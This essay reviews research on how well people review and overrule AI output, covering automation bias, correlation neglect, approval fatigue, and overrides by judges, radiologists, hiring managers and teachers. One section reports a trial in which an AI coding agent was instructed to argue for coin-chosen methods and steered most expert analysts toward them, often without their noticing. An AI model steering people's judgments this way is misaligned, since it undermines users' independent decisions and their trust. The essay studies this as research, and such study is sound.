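Some evidence suggests that professionals make this mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and neglected their overlap with what the radiologists already knew. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the experimenters explained that the radiologists and the AI were looking at the same chest X-ray, yet the radiologists acted as if none of the AI's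 information duplicated their own.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker first answered alone and stated a confidence level, then saw a chatbot's response (from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024) and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

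Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI's help, but workers gave its evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. Kong and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that workers ignored overlap completely, but could not estimate precisely how well workers allowed for it. The overlap was also small, at an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and there was almost none in moral reasoning.

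Distrust of the AI can even protect people who ignore the overlap between its evidence and their own, because they give less weight to the evidence they count twice. In Kong and colleagues' version of the model, a person who ignores overlap but otherwise weighs the AI correctly can lose accuracy once overlap passes 50%. At the weight these workers gave the AI, that could happen only above about 86%, far more overlap than anything in the data. So ignoring overlap, or correlation neglect, is a plausible risk when a radiologist and an AI read the same image, but it doesn't explain the shortfall in this experiment.

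Kong and colleagues also simulated workers who trusted the AI to the right degree. With GPT-4o, the simulated workers followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, while the real ones did so in 70%, and accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points. No real worker's trust was adjusted, although Infobae reports the gain as a result of adjusting people's trust. With Llama, the simulated workers did 1.4 points worse than the real ones. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the real workers' ability to read Llama's response and judge its reasoning. The simulation used only the worker's confidence and Llama's average accuracy on each question.

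### What changes as the AI improves

The same experiment shows what happened with a weaker and a stronger AI:

| | AI alone | Worker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |

The difference for Llama is too small to distinguish from chance, while the loss for GPT-4o is statistically significant. If c and s were the same with both models, these figures would imply that workers corrected about 34% of wrong answers and spoiled about 8% of right ones. Corrections and mistakes would then cancel out at a model accuracy of about 81%. This is a rough estimate, because two unknowns can always fit two results, so the fit doesn't test whether c and s were the same. Workers may have treated the two models' errors differently.

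Another experiment is less favourable to human review. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people who chose to open a chatbot followed its correct advice over 90% of the time and its incorrect advice about 80% of the time. They therefore corrected at most about 20% of wrong answers (c) and spoiled fewer than 10% of right ones (s). If those limits were the actual rates, the break-even point would be 67%, and if s were only 5%, it would be 80%. The experiment used puzzles designed to provoke a wrong first guess, so c may be higher on ordinary work.

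Both c and s are likely to change as an AI improves. Once an AI stops making obvious mistakes, the subtle ones that remain are harder for a reviewer to catch, so c tends to fall. Reviewers may also come to trust the AI more and override it less, which lowers both c and s. Suppose an AI improves to 95% accuracy and c falls from 0.40 to 0.20. If s falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the break-even point rises to 95.2% and the reviewer still helps slightly. If s stays at 0.05, the break-even point drops to 80% and the reviewer makes the decisions less accurate overall.

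In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* predicts that the gap between what an AI could achieve alone and what people achieve with it will widen as AI advances. It argues that people underestimate accurate systems and want to feel that they have contributed. If c and s stay fixed, the gap widens but cannot exceed s, because the reviewer spoils only that share of the AI's right answers. If better AI leads people to override it less, the gap may narrow.

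Chess is the usual example of a human contribution that shrank. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, former world champion Garry Kasparov described a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people with computers beat the strongest machines playing alone, and the winners were two amateurs running three computers. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at getting the computers to examine the right positions deeply.

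That result does not show how much the people contributed, because the teams used different hardware and software from the machines they beat. A proper test would match a program against the same program with a human partner. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any person, so a partner would have far fewer mistakes to correct. If a program chose a sound move 99% of the time, a partner who corrected 40% of its mistakes would still add more mistakes than they removed if they spoiled more than about 0.4% of its sound moves.

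In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, top-level games now nearly always end in draws. We would expect this if people had little left to add to the programs' play, but it doesn't prove that they add nothing, because two very strong sides may draw whether or not people help.

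## Why do reviewers accept wrong answers?

A reviewer may accept a wrong answer because he never checked it, or because he worked out the right answer but then switched to the machine's. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer in place of one's own checking. They lower c, the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects.

Researchers studied the problem long before today's AI. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who worked on industrial process control, described an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in highly automated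 cockpits. Some missed a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and some followed its advice even though other instruments contradicted it. Recent experiments with AI mostly test whether people follow wrong advice.

### What wrong advice costs

Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running the since-superseded GPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which version each participant had received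 then scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Since some physicians didn't look at the advice and half the cases contained no planted error, reading a wrong recommendation probably lowered scores by more than 14 points.

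The trial had no group without AI, though, so some of the 14-point gap may come from sound advice helping one group rather than flawed advice harming the other. If these physicians would have scored 75% on their own, the sound advice raised one group's score by about ten points and the flawed advice lowered the other's by only about two. If they would have scored 85%, the flawed advice caused the whole gap.

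In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu point out that wrong information from a colleague misleads doctors too. The trial cannot settle this because no participant received the same wrong advice from a person. The errors are just as dangerous to patients either way, but if doctors give too much weight to any confident second opinion, teaching them about the weaknesses of language models addresses only part of the problem. It is also unclear whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every participant had taken it.

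TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments, with 3,132 participants, in which Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro compared people who saw an AI's suggestions with people who had no AI. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. The AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. People who saw them admitted ignorance much less often, and were about a third as accurate and nearly twice as confident as people without AI. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. This is clear evidence that wrong advice does harm, although real AI systems are right much more often than the AI in these experiments.

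### Less search for evidence

Checking takes time, and a plausible answer makes it seem unnecessary. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They made generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or saw such evidence and misread it.

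In a hypothetical case, an agent writes a program that calculates loan interest but mishandles leap years. A reviewer might do a generic check, running the program once to see whether the figure looks sensible. But only a loan that runs through 29 February would reveal the error, and a reviewer who doesn't suspect a problem with dates has no particular reason to test one.

Reviewers also check more carefully when they expect more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests this with a language model reviewing drafts of briefs for a client, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the model was given the true error rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure got through. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. The model corrected the error in every review where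 it looked up a line that exposed it.

The model's instructions also specified how burdensome checking was, so we can't learn from the experiment how bored or tired a person would get. But it isolates one cause that could also apply to people. A reviewer who can recognise an error will still miss it if he thinks errors are too rare to be worth looking for.

People do miss errors that a single lookup would expose. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing that cited non-existent cases. The lawyer who filed it didn't catch them, and neither did the trial court, which relied on the cases in an order that an appeal court later vacated.

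### Anchoring on the answer shown

People who see an answer before forming their own may adjust too little from it, which psychologists call anchoring. They may also look mainly for evidence that fits it. If this is why reviewers accept wrong answers, making them answer before they see the AI's recommendation should help.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had scored 96% in validation, but set it to be correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording.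 The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. With only two possible answers, this means they agreed with 42% of the wrong recommendations in that last block. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block, and in the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people had done before seeing its recommendation.

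Answering first did not help overall, and in the last block the group that answered first scored 52%, against 65% for the other group. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so the 95% interval for that gap runs from roughly −2 to 27 points. The trial is therefore better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm.

This group's first answers did not become less accurate over the four blocks, so these participants could still judge the heart sounds as well as before, but they gave up right answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants took disagreement with a system reported to be so accurate as a sign that they were wrong.

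If the AI had still been right 96% of the time, it would have been sensible to defer to it in most disagreements. Participants needed to notice that this figure no longer applied. Only six of the 48 reported noticing a decline unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

The fall to 58% may have other causes too. The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one Schlicker and colleagues paired each sound with the picture from a different recording. They meant this as an extra clue that the system was failing, but they cannot separate its effect from the effect of the wrong recommendations.

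### The effort of correcting

Reviewers can usually accept an answer with a single click, but to reject it they often have to supply a better answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of that extra work. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas figures, each shown beside the company report table from which an AI had supposedly taken it. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand, basing the errors on ones that language models had made. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the correct figure.

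Workers who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures overall. They accepted more of the wrong figures but also flagged fewer of the right ones, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and the difference was not significant once Beck and colleagues accounted for the workers' characteristics. The extra effort lowered both c and s, the share of right answers that a reviewer spoils. Only three of the seven figures used for scoring were right. With a more accurate AI, the same two changes would have raised overall accuracy.

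Lack of effort was also not the main reason workers missed the hardest errors. They caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying their best.

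The strongest predictor of performance was a worker's attitude to AI and automation, which Beck and colleagues had measured a week earlier. Sceptical workers accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Scepticism suited this task because most of the scored figures were wrong, but it could do more harm than good with a more accurate AI. The researchers had attitude scores for only 1,230 of the workers, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect accuracy.

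### Many checks and few errors

AI agents carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages, and the people who supervise them may have to approve one request after another. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Long runs of correct answers make this worse. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues described the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. *Flow-by-Flow* cites rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions in AI-written clinical summaries, and argues that such rates are low enough to escape attention when reviewers check one item at a time. A clinician who checked 20 summaries a day would come across invented content about once every three or four days.

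The experiments above don't reproduce these conditions. The AI was wrong on half of the heart-sound recordings, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases in their flawed-advice group. If the low-prevalence effect carries over to reading AI output, people reviewing a very accurate system would catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants did. To test this with natural errors, a study would need about 6,800 summaries to collect 100 cases of invented content at a rate of 1.47%. Researchers can plant errors to save time, but *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted defects can make detection look better than it is.

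### Fewer corrections at the same accuracy

An organisation that tracks only its reviewers' overall accuracy can miss automation bias. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without AI help on 3,957 questions relevant to supervising AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. The study recruited 416 people online and took the most common answer among three people as the human answer to each question.

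In one condition, people answered alone. In another, they saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short reason. Sonnet answering by itself was right 65.3% of the time. For every 1,000 questions, the percentages that Shi and colleagues report work out roughly like this:

| | Right where Sonnet was right (653 questions) | Right where Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | Total right |
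|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People shown Sonnet's candidates | 546 | 71 | 617 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. People's accuracy rose on the questions that Sonnet got right but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong. A second kind of help, in which Google's Gemini split a question into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high, had a similar effect. Overall accuracy rose slightly to 64.5%, while accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

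Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, people judged correctly 89.7% of the time alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's help. With AI assistance, they became more accurate on safe plans.

Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. In the questions about lying models, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of the people who chose from the list picked the right one. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence scores, so people were not simply following the order or the scores. Sonnet's preferred answer may have come with a more convincing reason, or whatever misled Sonnet may also have misled people.

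Shi and colleagues describe their comparison as observational, so the figures do not prove that the help caused the drop. The people who answered alone never saw Sonnet's answers, so the 36.7% is the share of questions Sonnet got wrong that people got right on their own, not the share of its errors that they spotted and corrected. On two sets of factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when tested alone but not when it helped people, so some of the answers it gave alone may have differed from the ones people saw. The effect of help ranged from a gain of more than 30 points on questions about bias to a loss of 26.3 points on one factual set.

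A majority vote among three reviewers does not help if all three lean towards the AI's answer. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot in which people who corrected machine suggestions made more systematic errors than people who started from scratch. Reviewers who copy the AI's suggestions also copy any bias in them.

### When neither answer is wrong

In a trial published on 27 October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic measured how far an AI agent can steer experts. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes the trial in detail. Fifty analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme. They made four choices, each between two reasonable methods. For example, they could measure productivity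 by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost, as The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* explains.

For each choice, a coin toss decided which of two methods the agent would favour. The researchers told the agent to argue for that method without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it. Analysts, who didn't know the agent had been told to favour a method, chose the favoured one 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time, because the coin would have matched their own preference half the time.

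Analysts who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, but in only 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% used at least one of the agent's arguments to explain their choices, while 15% said the arguments came from the agent. About half (52%) felt the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's.

These results measure deference rather than error, because both methods were defensible. An analyst with no strong preference between them could reasonably accept a good argument for either. The same analyst might have resisted an argument for a bad method, so the 86% does not measure the share of wrong answers that reviewers accept. Measuring that would require an agent that sometimes argued for a clearly wrong method.

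The agent had less influence on the final recommendation, which depended more on the numbers. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured something else. TecnoAndroid reports that this effect was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The researchers acknowledge that they deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and they tested only one task.

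Deference can cause problems even when each choice is reasonable. If many analysts use an agent with the same leaning, they will tend to choose the same methods. A reader who then treats their studies as independent would be making the error called correlation neglect.

### Approving an agent's actions

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use agents, based partly on tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post about the study, 80% of the tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface for developers had some safeguard and 73% had some form of human involvement. Neither figure measures how often someone examined a request and approved it.

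Even a true approval rate would reveal little by itself about the quality of review. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, a careful user might refuse 18 of the harmful requests and five harmless ones, approving 97.7% overall. A user who refuses 23 requests at random also approves 97.7%, but stops fewer than one harmful request on average.

If we know how many requests were harmful, we can use the approval rate to work out the most a reviewer can have caught. A user who approved 99.5% of these 1,000 requests refused only five, so he stopped at most a quarter of the harmful ones. Without that number, a rate near 100% could mean either that the user has stopped reading or that the agent rarely asks to do anything dangerous.

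The approval rate also depends on which requests reach the user. If he lets the agent read files without asking, many easy approvals disappear from the count, and his approval rate may fall even though he is no more careful. A company could test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting harmful requests among the real ones and counting how many they refuse, though planted requests may be easier to spot.

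## When people overrule an AI, are they usually right?

Most of the field evidence suggests that people are not usually right when they overrule an AI, although a minority overrule well and some kinds of override succeed far more often than others. When a reviewer and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right, so overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. If one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the share that must be right for overrides to do more good than harm changes.

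An experiment at a German savings bank allows a rough estimate of how often people are right when they overrule an AI. In September 2021, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*) asked 27 bankers whether customers should invest in various personal loans. Each banker judged ten loans before and after seeing the default risk an AI had assigned to them. The AI, a neural network trained on loans up to 2018, predicted defaults correctly 73% of the time in tests. The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 81 of 270 cases (30%) and were about three percentage points less accurate overall. This implies that the bankers were right in about 45% of the disagreements. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so the true share could easily be half.

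The bankers saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, so some may not have realised they were disagreeing with it. In these disagreements, they did about as well as chance.

### Why a person might disagree

A reviewer may have information that the system lacks. Teachers in an experiment reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gave the example of a pupil who has missed lessons through illness, which is information a grading program would not have. An override based on a fact like this has a good chance of being right if the fact matters to the outcome.

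A reviewer may also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. The term comes from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

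This aversion is not universal. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did, and their accuracy suffered.

Finally, a reviewer may think well of the AI and still give its evidence too little weight. People often do this with advice from other people too, so it need not reflect their attitude to machines. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts online responded too little to an AI's predictions. They attribute this largely to people's overconfidence in their own judgment.

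We can't tell from a single case why a reviewer overrode an AI, but different causes should produce different patterns over many cases. If reviewers have useful extra information, they will override wrong answers more often than right ones. If they simply dislike machines, they will override both at similar rates. If they give the AI too little weight, they will stick to their first answer even when the AI has strong evidence against it.

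### Judging overrides without seeing every outcome

When a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. This is the selective labels problem again. A second difficulty is that a judge might override an algorithm either because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant's risk or because she wants to release more people than its designers did. She is claiming to predict better than the algorithm only in the first case.

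*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) deals with the second difficulty by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the paper compares her with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Because both release the same number of people, any difference in misconduct comes from which people they release. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends.

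To work out how many of the 80% of defendants released under the rule would have misbehaved, they need outcomes for some people whom the judge detained. They can estimate these from other judges' decisions because the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose that, among defendants with scores below a certain cut-off, 12% of those released misbehave when judges release 80%, and 13% do when judges release 90%. If that trend continues, 14% would misbehave if all of them were released, which is the algorithm's misconduct rate at that cut-off.

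The answer depends heavily on this step. If Angelova and colleagues had only assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They got similar results from several ways of extending the trend, including a cautious one that stops at the most lenient judge and puts bounds on the rest.

### Bail judges

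The judges worked in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. They made the decisions between October 2016 and March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The algorithm was a points system based on factors such as age and criminal record. It gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and used them to recommend release or detention.

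Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference probably lies in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also seemed to react to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while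 on release, they were much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases.

A court would find it hard to pick out the better judges in advance, because they resembled the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These results rest on the assumption that the judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city requires that, but a judge who also tried to avoid detaining parents of young children, for example, would look like a poor predictor even if she understood the risks perfectly. Angelova and colleagues found similar results across different types of misconduct and groups of defendants, which makes other aims a less likely explanation but does not rule them out.

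Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about a bail algorithm in their randomised trial in Dane County. Showing the judge the algorithm's recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and the recommendations alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge had seen them. The trial differed from Angelova and colleagues' study in its tool, court and method of comparison. The trial tested the algorithm's recommendations as they stood, while Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate. An algorithm could therefore rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still make worse decisions because its cut-off is too strict or too lenient.

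Judges may also follow an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges taking less of the blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it. If so, judges may be reluctant to release someone against an algorithm's advice even when they have good reason to, and some correct overrides never happen.

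### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the results but could still hire a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires, as measured by how long the new workers stayed.

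Hoffman and colleagues could not judge each override because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done, so they compared managers instead. If managers overruled the test because they had spotted something it missed, those who did so more often should have made better hires. They found the opposite, which suggests that many managers were acting on bias or poor judgment. This evidence is observational, so managers who often overruled the test may also have differed in other ways, such as how well they treated new staff. The result is also an average, and some individual overrides were probably right.

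The bail score and the job test are both old and simple compared with current AI. This probably makes the results more worrying for human review, because a simple tool leaves out more information that a person could add. But a modern system that explains its reasoning might make its errors easier for people to spot.

### Radiologists who moved too little

In bail and hiring, researchers have to infer why people disagreed with the algorithm. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, could measure this more directly because many of their radiologists gave estimates for the same patients both with and without AI. The experiment, mentioned earlier in connection with correlation neglect, involved 227 radiologists and 324 past patients. Part of it ran between January and May 2022, according to Agarwal's trial registration, *Human Experts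 and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that estimated the probability of various chest conditions from an X-ray.

The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. The researchers treated the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer, since many of these conditions have no definitive test.

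The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could use information the AI lacked. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal combination of a radiologist's judgment and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

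To find out what went wrong, they estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that he doesn't. The model is

log(final odds) = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(own odds)

Here the AI factor is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1. For the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own.

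Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a disease (odds of 0.25), and the AI's prediction contains entirely new evidence that should multiply those odds by six. Her odds should rise to 1.5, or a 60% chance. With the estimated weights, she would raise her estimate only to about 32%. If she treats patients whose risk is above 50%, she will fail to treat this one.

Simple distrust does not seem to explain this. The researchers had told the radiologists how well the AI performed and shown them 50 examples of its output. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. Kong and colleagues found that online workers using more recent chatbots gave the AI similarly little weight.

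But giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself explain why the radiologists gained nothing. In the model, a radiologist who made only that mistake would always do at least as well with the AI as without it, because their estimate would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The radiologists' other mistake, correlation neglect, can move an estimate in the wrong direction.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a shadow on the X-ray and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Since 30% is above the usual 10%, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence will become more confident that the patient has the condition. But the AI has analysed the same shadow and given a lower estimate, so she should probably become less confident. In the data, when the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists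 raised their estimates on average, although a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a condition was absent and worsened their performance when it was unsure. These effects roughly cancelled out. About 48% of radiologists did better with the AI. Given how radiologists used it, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

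### Overrides with a specific reason

Some of the best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a technical fault. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The staff who screen these calls see a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, the system miscalculated some of its inputs, so some of the scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what those scores should have been.

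Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could read the family's records and had heard what the caller said, which gave them a way to notice when a score didn't fit. General distrust of the algorithm cannot explain the difference, because it would have led them to override correct scores just as often.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could identify wrong scores without knowing what later happened to each child. But a corrected score is still only a prediction, so the study does not show how many overrides were right. It does show that people can catch errors caused by faulty data, which may be easier to spot than a subtle weakness in a model that is working as intended. Screeners' discretion may also have narrowed racial disparities.

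Companies can check every override of a sales forecast, because they eventually learn how much they sold. In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Statistical software produced each initial forecast, and planners could then adjust it. At three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average.

Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Downward adjustments were also much more likely to help than upward ones. A planner who learns that a supermarket chain will stop stocking a product might cut a forecast from 1,000 units to 600. If the company then sells 620, the planner has reduced the error from 380 units to 20. A planner who raises the forecast to 1,030 because business feels good may only be adding noise. Fildes and colleagues attributed the poor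 record of upward adjustments to optimism.

The size of an adjustment is only a rough sign that the planner had a good reason for it, and a large adjustment based on a false rumour would do a lot of damage. The forecasting software was also much simpler than current AI, which may already account for some planned promotions or lost customers. But any system will miss a fact that nobody has given it. The forecasting results fit the evidence on the better bail judges, who also seemed to gain their advantage from relevant facts outside the score.

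### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

Researchers can separate distrust of a machine from disagreement with its answer by keeping the answer the same and changing only who is said to have given it. Goulas and colleagues did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an AI grader. The researchers had chosen the mark themselves, and it was always wrong. A checklist showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other. The teachers then gave their own mark.

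When the mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.6 points away if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points (interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the error under the colleague label. When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference, but the interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

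Algorithm aversion would predict the opposite result for harsh marks, with teachers correcting the AI more than the colleague. The teachers were nonetheless slightly unwilling, on average, to let an AI grade pupils, and they rated the AI grader less favourably than the colleague. People's stated views of AI may therefore be a poor guide to when they will overrule it.

The explanation is less clear than the result. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence, and that the AI's perceived ability accounts for most of the effect. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when its mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more able. Teachers also gave these ratings after they had marked the work, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

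The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. The checklist also made the errors unusually easy to see. In ordinary marking, teachers might rely more on a suggested mark because they are less sure of the right one, or they might examine it more carefully.

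### What a banker adds if not accuracy

The German bankers did not improve on the AI's recommendations, but they changed how customers responded to them. Yang and colleagues gave customers visiting the bank's branches money to invest in ten of the loans. Each customer made an initial choice, received advice, and could then choose again. Some received the AI's advice, some received advice from a banker working with the AI, and some received advice from a banker without being told that the banker was working with an AI.

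Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had taken part, especially for riskier loans. A follow-up online experiment suggested that the reason was emotional trust in the banker. A belief that a banker and an AI together give better advice was probably not the reason, since mentioning the AI as well made no significant difference.

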